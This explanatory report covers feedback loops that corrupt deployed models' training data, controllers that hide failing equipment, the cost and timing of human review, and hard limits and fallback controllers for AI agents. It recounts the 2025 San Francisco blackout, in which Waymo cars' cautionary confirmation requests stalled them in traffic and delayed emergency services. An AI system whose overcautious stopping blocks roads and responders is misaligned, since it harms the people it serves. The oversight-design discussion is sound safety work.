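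Updating a model normally helps, because medicine and patients change. In the simulation without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years. With feedback, the updated model did worse than the old one. Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgement slowed the damage considerably. Basing their trust on the model's error rate on the original records helped with one type of model but not with another, whose error rate on those records fell as it learned from corrupted data.

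Adam and colleagues also tried an alarm that detects a sudden change in how many recorded deaths the model had predicted. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, the alarm went off after 20 new patients, before the false positive rate had risen. For one trained on 100 patients, it went off after 30 new patients, and by then the false positive rate had risen from 20 to 46 percent.

A second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), assumed full automation, so every false alarm became a label. It used hospital, income and credit data and neural networks of several sizes. When the false positive rate started at 20 percent on the hospital data, the largest network deteriorated much faster than a simple model because it could fit the false labels more closely. At 10 percent, size made no clear difference. Methods for finding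 the false labels did no better than chance on the credit data. Discarding every new case the model had flagged was crude but worked best.

Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients' data but nobody sees its predictions. In the ward, a silent trial would have measured the model's true precision of 60 percent. But as Adam and colleagues point out, it cannot reveal error amplification, because hidden predictions don't change any outcomes.

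Both studies are about errors that create false labels, and the second explicitly excludes successful alerts like those in the ward. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated successful alerts with data from 130,000 patients. In one simulation, only 5 percent of correct alerts prevented a death. After one retraining, the model's AUC dropped from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it leaves unflagged, dropped from 0.44 to 0.27. The simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients correctly left unflagged died of neglect, so the prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop.

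One model can also damage another's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a model that predicts death. When half of the correct kidney alerts prevented harm, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the second model's training data. The second model's AUC hardly changed, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The team that builds the second model might not know that the first exists.

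Evidence from real use suggests a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system that has warned of deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They used clinicians' responses and patient charts to estimate how often an alert changed the outcome, then used those estimates to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 percent, but the changes added up over time. The study covers one system in one hospital, so the effect may differ elsewhere, but it is a better guide than a simulation with assumed rates.

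Retraining a model on data in which treatment prevented bad outcomes makes it underestimate risk. In the ward's log, flagged patients have a risk of only 12 percent. If the hospital treats patients above 20 percent, an updated model may flag none of them, and then all 20 will deteriorate. The next update would then restore the alerts. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, identified the general problem that when a risk score already drives treatment, its replacement learns risks that the treatment has lowered.

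### Control that hides a failing part

A record can mislead people even if no model learns from it. Suppose dust clogs the air filters in the server room, and each week the fans lose 2 percent of their original cooling power. The controller adjusts the fan speed to bring the temperature back to its target. If the fans started at 40 percent of full speed, after w weeks they must run at 40/(1 − 0.02w) percent to deliver the same cooling.

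| Week | Cooling power left | Fan speed | Temperature | Largest heat load the fans can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 24 °C | 2.5 times normal |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 24 °C | 2 times normal |
| 20 | 60% | 67% | 24 °C | 1.5 times normal |
| 25 | 50% | 80% | 24 °C | 1.25 times normal |
| 30 | 40% | 100% | 24 °C | normal |

The temperature log looks perfect for 30 weeks. In week 31, the fans are already at full capacity and can no longer keep the room cool. A busy day could cause the failure much earlier, since by week 20 the fans can't handle 1.6 times the normal load. Either failure would look sudden to the technician. The same mechanism can hide a fault in automated insulin delivery.

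The better the controller holds the temperature, the less an overseer can learn about the equipment from the temperature alone. The signs of trouble are in the fan speed, so an overseer should log the controller's commands and set an alarm on the remaining fan capacity. A fixed alarm at 80 percent fan speed would go off in week 25. An alarm that compares fan speed with workload could go off months earlier, because by week 10 the fan speed has risen from 40 to 50 percent with no change in server load.

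A short test gives a more direct answer. The technician raises the fan speed by 10 percentage points for five minutes and measures how far the temperature falls. If it falls half as far as it did when the filters were new, the fans have lost half their cooling power.

### The loop record and its overrides

To interpret an outcome, an overseer needs to know what the agent forecast and what anyone did about it. Xie and colleagues list the minimum contents of a loop record. The record for one patient in the ward might contain the following.

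| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:05 on 3 March |
| Data available at that time | Pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results up to 14:00 |
| Model version | 3.1 |
| Forecast | 62% risk of deterioration within 24 hours |
| Policy | Treat if the risk is above 50% |
| Action | Treatment started at 16:10 |
| Overrides, limits and other context | Nurse delayed treatment to wait for a test result |
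| Outcome | No deterioration by 14:05 on 4 March |

Without the forecast and the action, the last row looks like evidence that the patient was never at risk. An analyst who has both can see that the treatment may have worked, but even the full record can't show what would have happened without it. The record is also hard to assemble, because the forecasting, decision and logging software often belong to different teams. Xie and colleagues consider it an open problem to design a standard that is complete but still simple enough to use.

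Cases where a nurse overrode the alert can mislead an analyst about what happens without treatment, because nurses don't override alerts at random. If they skip treatment for patients who look well, the untreated patients will do better than average, and the alerts will seem less accurate than they are. Logging the reason for an override helps only if the entry includes what the nurse noticed.

Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion before and after they see the model's prediction. The difference shows how much the prediction influenced the clinician. Because this takes time, the researchers suggest doing it only for a random sample of patients.

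### Randomised and withheld actions

Withholding an action at random is the most reliable way to learn what happens without it. If chance alone decides which flagged patients go untreated, those patients resemble the treated ones, so their outcomes give an unbiased estimate of the model's precision. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, recommend this over pausing the treatment for everyone, because a pause leaves the staff who provide it without work. They also developed a way to use the treated group's data, which makes the estimate more precise in small trials.

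Withholding treatment from a random half of the ward's flagged patients would provide this information, but about 6 more patients in every 100 would deteriorate. The estimate of precision would be based on only 12 or 13 people, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

Withholding a treatment is unethical when there is already good evidence that it prevents serious harm, even if withholding it would give a cleaner measure of a model's accuracy. A trial is easier to justify when experts disagree about whether the treatment works, which medical researchers call equipoise. Even then, patients should normally consent, an ethics board should approve the plan, and the researchers should agree in advance when to stop.

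Some designs avoid this conflict. If the hospital can make follow-up calls to only half of the eligible patients, choosing them by lottery reaches as many people as any other method. Researchers can also randomise between two treatments that seem equally good, or offer extra checks to some unflagged patients. In the server room, an agent could skip a small fan adjustment for one step, as long as a hard rule still applied at 27 °C and any harm would take much longer to develop than the test lasted.

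Adam and colleagues doubted in 2020 that clinics would accept randomisation, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treats similar patients differently. This is a strong objection to randomising the predictions, but a weaker one to an open trial that leaves the predictions unchanged and randomises who receives an optional treatment.

A fixed rule that always applies is good for safety, but it leaves no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. If a policy treats every patient above a threshold, for example, the log contains no untreated patients above it. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual statistical correction, which gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to receive their treatment, cannot work in that case.

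### Causal estimates and their assumptions

An operator who cannot withhold an action can instead estimate its effect and correct for it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that *Performative Prediction* compares models with each other, not with having no model, so it offers little help here.

In the ward, 3 of the 25 flagged patients deteriorated despite treatment. If the treatment prevents a share e of deteriorations, 3/(1 − e) patients would have deteriorated without it. With e = 80 percent, that is 15 patients, which gives the correct precision of 60 percent. But if the analyst believes that e is 70 percent, the estimated precision is 40 percent, and with 85 percent it is 80 percent. A fairly small disagreement about the treatment's effect can therefore make a good model look mediocre.

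The analyst could take the value of e from an earlier trial, assuming that the treatment works equally well on this ward, or estimate it from the ward's own records. Using the records requires assuming that they contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that patients of every relevant kind sometimes went untreated. The analyst can use the records to refute the assumption about untreated patients, but not to confirm that nobody acted on unrecorded information. An honest report would therefore state the assumptions and give a range, such as 40 to 80 percent, rather than a single figure.

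Such estimates are harder with time series because an analyst who counts only the first reading after an action can miss much of its effect. If the fan speed has always followed the temperature by a fixed rule, the log also contains no example of a different fan speed under the same conditions until the technician's five-minute test adds one.

### Agents that learn from outcomes and remember them

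Some forecasting agents now update themselves as outcomes arrive. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TimEvolve, which gets forecasts from several numerical models, builds candidate forecasts from them, and stores them all before the outcome is known. It then scores every stored forecast against the outcome, including those it did not use, and adjusts how much it relies on each model. TimEvolve had the best average rank among 15 methods across eight kinds of data.

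Hu and colleagues state that this method assumes the forecasts do not affect the outcome. If someone connected such an agent to the fans, the assumption would fail. Suppose model A forecasts 27 °C and model B forecasts 24.5 °C. The agent acts on A's forecast and speeds up the fans, and the room ends up at 24.5 °C. The agent then records an error of 2.5 °C for A and none for B, so it relies more on B. After enough successful warnings, it would stop using the model that gave them. Storing the forecasts in advance would still prevent anyone from rewriting them later, but the agent would also need to store its action and account for it when scoring the forecasts.

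Memory can cause the same error without any retraining. A language-model agent might write itself the note "Forecast 27 °C, actual 24.5 °C, forecast too high" and read it before its next decision. Each time it reuses the note, it treats the effect of its own fans as a fact about the room. Xie and colleagues propose labeling every stored observation as a natural reading, a response to an action, or an unresolved mixture of the two. The agent would then write that the fans went from 40 to 70 percent after the forecast, and that nobody knows how hot the room would otherwise have become.

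## Where should a rule act, and where should a person decide?

A note that separates natural readings from responses to an agent's action corrects the agent's next forecast, but it cannot undo the last action. To stop an error before it does harm, an operator must add a check to the loop and decide whether a rule or a person performs it. That choice depends on which errors can be detected at the point of the check, how much time is left, how much effort a review takes and how many questions arrive at once.

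### Six places for a check

In the server room, an error can enter the sensor data, the forecast, the proposed command or the actuator, the device that carries out the command. Two more checks happen outside any single pass through the loop. One adds up all the agents' actions, and the other tests a retrained model before it replaces the old one.

| Check on | Example | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
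| Input data | Reject a reading that jumps 10 °C in five minutes | Broken sensors, late readings, conditions outside the training range | A sensor stuck at a believable 22 °C; bad decisions based on good data |
| Forecast | Compare it with a second model's forecast | Impossible or erratic forecasts | Errors that both models share; a bad policy |
| Proposed action | Hold any command that changes fan speed by more than 30 points | Commands that are too large or make no sense in context | A wrong command of ordinary size; a command that never comes |
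| Actuator | Keep the fans at 50 percent or above when the room is over 27 °C | Any command that breaks the limit, whoever sent it | The cause of the command; its effects on other rooms |
| Total exposure | Add up the chilled water that all the rooms request | Small actions that are harmful together | A fault in one room that barely changes the total |
| Retraining | Test the new model on records that no model influenced | Errors that would otherwise become permanent | Today's bad action; conditions missing from the test records |

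The actuator is the natural place for a hard rule because every command has to pass through it, whether it comes from the agent, a technician or an intruder. A rule there can block a fan speed of 30 percent, but it has too little information to detect that a faulty sensor led to the command. A person is more useful earlier, when reviewing the forecast or the proposed action, because there may still be time to ask why the agent proposed something unusual.

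Someone has to be responsible for total exposure, because a technician watching one room cannot see a problem like the one with the shared chilled water. Retraining is the easiest of the six to leave to a person, since it happens rarely and can usually wait a day. The reviewer should check the number of false alarms as well as the overall score, because in the simulated hospital the false alarms multiplied while the score stayed flat.

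Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached the errors in their 95 failed runs. A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have reached 74 percent of them, task limits set at the start 67 percent, checks of the agent's beliefs against the environment 43 percent, and human review 33 percent. Human review was not the most direct control in any run. These figures are estimates, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. They suggest that adding a reviewer at the end is a poor substitute for checking evidence along the way.

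### The time a person needs

A person can prevent harm only if

detection delay + decision time + execution time ≤ time to harm.

The table applies this test to loops of different speeds. Apart from the transmission time in the first row, the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Time to harm | Time a person needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car | 2 seconds | 0.5 s transmission + 1.5 s reaction, then braking | Too slow |
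| A server room overheats, technician at the screen | 20 minutes | 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 minutes | In time |
| The same room at night, technician asleep at home | 20 minutes | 5 + 20 + 2 = 27 minutes | Too slow |
| An agent proposes a weekly stock order | 2 days | 1 hour | In time |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that messages between the company's driverless taxis and the remote staff who help them take about 150 milliseconds each way from centres in the United States and 250 from abroad. With the slower connection, a car at 30 miles an hour travels 6.7 metres between sending a picture and receiving an answer, even if the person answers instantly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* lists average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the industry, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.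 The car therefore has to control its own braking. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the cars' software can reject their advice.

The two server-room rows differ only in where the technician is. An operator who tests the design with daytime response times will conclude that a human can be the last safeguard, which is false at night. The relevant time is the slowest response the operator expects to rely on, plus the time the fans take to cool the room. A correct command given at minute 19 is too late because the fans still need time to work.

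In *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, Olavson, who leads a Google team that plans computing capacity, argues that forecasts updated at least daily leave no time for human review. This is sensible for a company that produces many forecasts, but too strict as a general rule, since a technician with one server room can check an odd forecast within minutes. When a control loop runs too fast for anyone to review its actions, people can still set its limits in advance and review the results afterwards.

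An approval step that passes the time test can still destabilise the loop by adding delay, so the operator has to check both.

### The cost of a review

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the chance that a reviewer catches the error. Let r be the cost of the reviewer's time and d the cost of the delay. A review is worthwhile when

p × L × c > r + d.

Suppose an agent orders stock for a chain of shops. Two percent of its orders are wrong, a wrong order costs $5,000, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors. Each review costs $25, made up of $10 in wages and $15 in delay. A review saves 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.6 = $60 on average, so the chain should review every order. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.5 percent, a review saves only $15, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 25/(5,000 × 0.6), or about 0.83 percent.

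c is worth measuring, because people miss more of an automated system's errors than designers tend to assume. Reviewers also reject good actions. If they wrongly change 1 percent of correct orders at a cost of $500 each, these mistakes add an average of about $4.90 to the cost of each review, which matters little at an error rate of 2 percent but more at 0.5 percent.

Reviewing every order is rarely the best option if the agent can rank its orders by risk. Suppose the riskiest tenth contains 80 percent of the errors. An order in that group is wrong 16 percent of the time, so a review saves $480 on average. In the other nine tenths, the error rate is 0.44 percent and a review saves about $13, which is less than the review costs, so the chain should review only the riskiest tenth.

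Olavson applies the same reasoning to Google's data centres. The company plans the buildings years ahead, and running out of space costs far more than leaving some empty, so each forecast is worth many hours of discussion. For server parts, Google's original process relied on internal customers' forecasts, and it was not uncommon for these to differ from the finance department's by a factor of two. The team then tried to replace people with purely statistical forecasts, but these would have required three times as much safety stock, and Google never used them. Olavson recommends that people and models each produce a forecast, and that the managers who will bear the cost of a mistake understand and approve the difference.

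Irreversible actions need separate treatment because this formula averages over many decisions. Suppose an order could bankrupt the chain, at a loss of $10 million, and someone estimates the chance at one in a million. A review is then worth $6 and fails the test. But the estimate is little more than a guess. Even 3,000 past orders without a disaster show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a review would be worth $6,000. With a range this wide, the calculation can't justify skipping the review.

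A cap on order size is better because it prevents the ruinous order with almost no downside. If the chain sometimes needs a very large order, it can require a person to approve it regardless of the formula's output, or split it into parts that can still be canceled. Requiring approval works here because a late order is only a nuisance. In an overheating room, waiting for approval can cause irreversible damage, so the rule has to specify a safe action to take in the meantime.

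### A queue of 1,000 vehicles

Both tests so far treat one decision at a time, as if a reviewer were always free. Suppose 1,000 driverless vehicles together send 200 questions an hour to ten remote workers. Each answer takes two minutes on average, so the team can handle 300 an hour. If the questions arrive at random, the standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives a 17 percent chance that a vehicle will have to wait for a worker. The average wait over all questions is six seconds.

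In an emergency, the same fleet starts to send 2,000 questions an hour. The backlog initially grows by 1,700 an hour, or 28 a minute. Growth then slows, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer asks nothing new. If n vehicles are waiting, the other 1,000 − n each ask two questions an hour, so

dn/dt = 2(1,000 − n) − 300, which gives n(t) = 850(1 − e^(−2t)) with t in hours.

| Time since the emergency began | Vehicles waiting | Wait for a new question |
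|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 241 | 48 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 537 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 1 hour | 735 | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| Eventually | 850 | 2 hours 50 minutes |

Each worker still answers 30 questions an hour, but 85 percent of the fleet ends up standing still. A manager who looked only at the workers' speed would not notice the problem.

Doubling the team to 20 workers lowers the final number of waiting vehicles only from 850 to 700, because vehicles that get an answer drive on and soon send another question. Keeping up with 2,000 questions an hour would take about 67 workers. If a rule could safely settle nine in ten questions without a person, the original ten workers would be enough.

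The backlog also outlasts the emergency. If conditions return to normal after one hour, the team would need another four and a half hours to answer every remaining question. Many of those questions will no longer need an answer, so the software should withdraw each one once its cause has gone.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Something close to this happened to Waymo when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so they can cross without help. But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone replies. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its service. They had worked in smaller outages.

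The main facts come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid driverless rides. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark; the cars have no notable trouble |
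| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
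| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

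The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the main bottleneck was the confirmation step. This check was meant to prevent collisions, but it left cars standing in the road. Waymo points out that its count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and by other drivers. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, though it says it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars and the outage. In seven of the 42 incidents, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

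The problem spread from the queue to the emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests for remote help. A sensible design would have kept the hotline separate from those requests, because the city needs it when the cars are stuck.

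In the days after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another possible cause of the delays in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require answering particular cars first. A queue that ignores this can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage explains. Smith calls this speculation. Smith also questions what a car does while it waits, because stopping is not a safe default if the car pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not.

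Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, although the distinction isn't sharp, because the software generated the requests. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five hotline calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

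Outsiders still can't apply the capacity test to Waymo. In February 2026, the company reported about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. But the test also requires the number of help requests, and all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

### What changed after the blackout

Waymo made two changes to manage the queue. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals surge. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service, and by then many cars were stuck. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context so that they send fewer requests. One person's decision about a region then replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also created a system for prioritising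 problems and given its hotline staff more training.

Regulators concentrated on response times. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026) requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The department can now also limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it. The announcement mentions licensing and training standards for remote workers but no minimum staffing level, so a company could meet those standards and still have too few people in an emergency. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

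The next large test came on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars contributed to gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks. In a letter covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie linked the event to the December blackout and cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". A fix for one kind of emergency does little in a different kind. Marking a blackout region, for example, would not have helped with a crowd leaving a fireworks show.

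That month, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a call to action from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, described a pattern of autonomous vehicles interfering with first responders. A member of Congress then proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

In August the CPUC still approved Waymo's expansion to more of California, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because the motor vehicle department decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

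### When an agent should ask for help

Waymo's confirmation request is an example of an escalation trigger, a condition that makes an agent stop and ask. Designers commonly use three:

- Uncertainty: the agent's own estimate is too vague, for example when it forecasts a room temperature between 22 and 31 °C.
- Disagreement: two models give different answers, such as 24 and 28 °C.
- Unfamiliar data: a reading lies outside the range in the training data.

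Each trigger can miss some errors. A model can give a wrong forecast a high confidence score, two models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and a stuck sensor can report a temperature in the usual range.

A fixed threshold also ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate this from past cases. Let a(x) be the agent's chance of error on case x, b(x) the person's chance of error, and q the cost of asking, including the delay. With L as the loss from an error, the agent should hand over the case when

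[a(x) − b(x)] × L > q.

Suppose the shops' ordering agent has a 10 percent chance of error on each of two orders. The first depends on a street festival that the local manager knows about, and the manager would be wrong only 2 percent of the time. The second depends on exchange rates, and the manager would be wrong 15 percent of the time. If an error loses $5,000 (L) and asking the manager costs $25 (q), then before that cost, asking saves $400 on average on the first order and loses $250 on average on the second. An uncertainty threshold that sends the first order to the manager would also send the second, because the agent is equally uncertain about both.

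Remote workers who advise driverless cars also make mistakes. According to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

To learn a(x) and b(x), designers need cases that both the agent and a person answered, along with the correct answers. In a closed loop, the correct answer is often missing because the action changed the outcome. The estimates also come mostly from ordinary days, when someone replies within seconds and q is small. In the emergency queue, a question asked after one hour takes almost two and a half hours to answer while the car blocks a street, so an agent that still uses the ordinary-day value of q will ask far too often.

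The larger problem is that triggers go off together. If 1,000 vehicles send questions independently, averaging 200 an hour in total, the hourly number typically varies by about 14 and rarely exceeds 245, so a team that can answer 300 an hour would have a comfortable margin. A blackout removes that independence, because every car in the area encounters the same unfamiliar signals within minutes. The three triggers are also closely related, since unfamiliar data tends to make a model uncertain and different models disagree. Using all three catches more individual errors but does not reduce the surge.

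One car's question about a dark traffic signal reveals little, but a jump from 200 to 2,000 questions an hour shows that something has happened to the whole area. A rule can count the questions and alert a manager within minutes. The manager can then answer the shared question once, as Waymo's region marking now allows.

If a shared answer is wrong, every car makes the same mistake, so the answer should cover a limited area and expire after a fixed time. Cars also need a safe way to wait when nobody replies, such as pulling out of the traffic lane before sending a request.

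### Checkpoints in a forecasting agent

When nothing is blocking a street, an agent can stop and wait for a person. *CastClaw* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting agent with several such stopping points. A user states in ordinary language what to forecast, how far ahead and within which limits. A language model then chooses the next step, such as examining past errors, looking up market news or testing an adjustment. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs each step and controls what the model may do.

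Rules and people have separate jobs in this design:

1. The model proposes a change to the current forecast.
2. The harness tests the change on past periods, using only information that was available at the time.
3. It adopts the change only if the test succeeds and the new forecast stays within the user's hard limits. Otherwise it keeps the old forecast and records the reason.
4. If repeated trials bring no improvement, the run pauses for a person. It also pauses when the model asks an expert a question, and a fixed cap limits the total number of trials.

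The user can correct the task, request another check or stop the run at any time. The harness cannot overwrite values the user supplied without telling them, but it tests the user's suggestions the same way it tests the model's. This testing is useful because poorly judged human corrections can make forecasts worse, according to evidence cited by Tao and colleagues.

In one run, a user supplied a 24-hour forecast of electricity prices on Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange. CastClaw analyzed the forecast's past errors, gathered market context and proposed an adjustment. On past data, the adjustment more than doubled the mean squared error, from 0.00139 to 0.00309. The harness therefore rejected it and kept the user's forecast, without needing a person to notice the mistake.

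The same rule could reject a good adjustment. For example, a trader may know that a large power plant will close tomorrow for the first time. No past period contains a similar event, so an adjustment for the closure may fail the historical test. A person should be able to override the rule in such a case, with a record of who did so and why.

Tao and colleagues report lower errors than 16 other methods on five sets of electricity prices, with average squared errors 14.9 percent below the best competitor's. They have not yet tested the system with parts removed or run a study with users, so the human checkpoints may contribute little to the accuracy, which could come mostly from the models and the historical test. All the evaluations were offline, so nobody acted on the forecasts. If a company ran a thousand copies during a price shock, many would probably pause at once, creating the same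 queue that Waymo faced.

### How much review a reliability target takes

An operator can measure an agent's need for review before deployment. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure in which the operator first sets a target, such as 76 percent correct results from the agent and its reviewers together. The next step is to find the cheapest review policy that meets it:

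minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y.

Here π is the policy that decides which cases go to a person, C is its average cost, R is the share of correct results and Y is the target. The operator then freezes the policy and tests it on new cases, because a policy tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on others. An optional second constraint limits the risk of rare, severe losses, which is one way to account for irreversible actions separately from the average.

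Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
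| Share of cases a person must review to reach 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, or about a third more human work. This is plausibly because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong. An operator who chose by accuracy alone would pick GPT-5.4 despite the extra work.

These shares depend on how good the reviewers are, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. A flawless reviewer who checked a random 12 percent of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its average accuracy to 76 percent. The reported shares are much higher, at least partly because the policy must meet the target on new cases with statistical confidence.

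The procedure is also harder to apply to a control agent. In a medical audit, sending a finished verdict to a clinician doesn't change it, so researchers can replay saved results under many policies. Chatrath and colleagues note that policies that change later steps, as in a closed loop, have to be run in the real environment or a simulation.

If people had to review the same share of the fan agent's 288 daily decisions as they did in these two systems, the agent would ask 85 or 113 questions a day, or about four or five an hour. One technician could handle that for a single room on an average day. But if the chilled water failed in a building with 40 such rooms and every agent asked at each step, the technician would face 480 questions an hour.

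## How do hard rules keep an agent within safe limits?

A technician who gets 480 questions an hour cannot protect 40 rooms, but a rule inside each fan unit can check every command in a fraction of a second. The simplest rules compare one number with a fixed limit. More complex rules use a model of the room to predict which commands will still be safe several steps later, so their protection depends on the model's accuracy.

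### Limits on commands

A range limit keeps each command between two values. If the fans must always run at between 30 and 100 percent of full speed, the rule is

actual speed = max(30, min(100, requested speed)),

so a request for 10 percent becomes 30. Engineers call this clamping.

A rate limit restricts how much the fan command can change in one step. With a limit of 20 percentage points, cutting the fans from 90 percent to 30 would take three steps, so one bad forecast couldn't do it, and the thermometer would give two new readings on the way. But raising the fans from 40 to 100 percent would also take three steps, or fifteen minutes, which is most of the twenty minutes before the servers suffer permanent damage. The limit should therefore apply only when the agent slows the fans down.

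Limits on single commands don't prevent harm that builds up over many commands. An ordering agent with a cap of 200 units per order can still buy 4,800 units in a day if it orders every hour. A budget limit adds up past commands and blocks any new one that would push the total over the budget. A limit on insulin doses can work the same way.

An automatic stop takes control away from the agent, for example after three rejected commands in a row or ten minutes without a message. Stock exchanges similarly use circuit breakers to halt trading. The designer has to decide what the equipment does after the stop. An ordering agent can usually stop ordering for a day, but stopping the fans would destroy the servers, so the automatic stop has to set them to full speed. A person should have to restart the agent, because a stop that resets itself lets the same fault return every few minutes.

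### When a reading within the limit is already too late

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a cooling system in commercial buildings whose controller can guarantee limits on its actions but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within their limits. For example, a designer can guarantee a limit on fan speed because the fan unit enforces it directly, but no one can set the temperature directly.

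*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the constraint now, and the safe set, the smaller group of states from which the controller can keep satisfying it for all time. The difference matters most near the limit. In the paper's example, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no braking can prevent the crash.

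Suppose the server room must stay at or below 30 °C, busy servers warm it by 1 °C per step, and a change in fan speed takes two steps to have any effect. At 29 °C the room is within its limit, but it will reach 31 °C even if the fans go to full speed immediately. The last safe reading is 28 °C, so an alarm at 30 °C would come at least ten minutes too late.

### Simplex and the fallback controller

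The Simplex design builds on this idea. It combines an agent that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller that engineers have tested thoroughly, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the equipment. In the server room, the fallback runs the fans at full speed. At each step the monitor does the following:

1. It predicts the next reading if the agent's command goes through.
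2. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the room at or below 30 °C from there.
3. If so, the agent's command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

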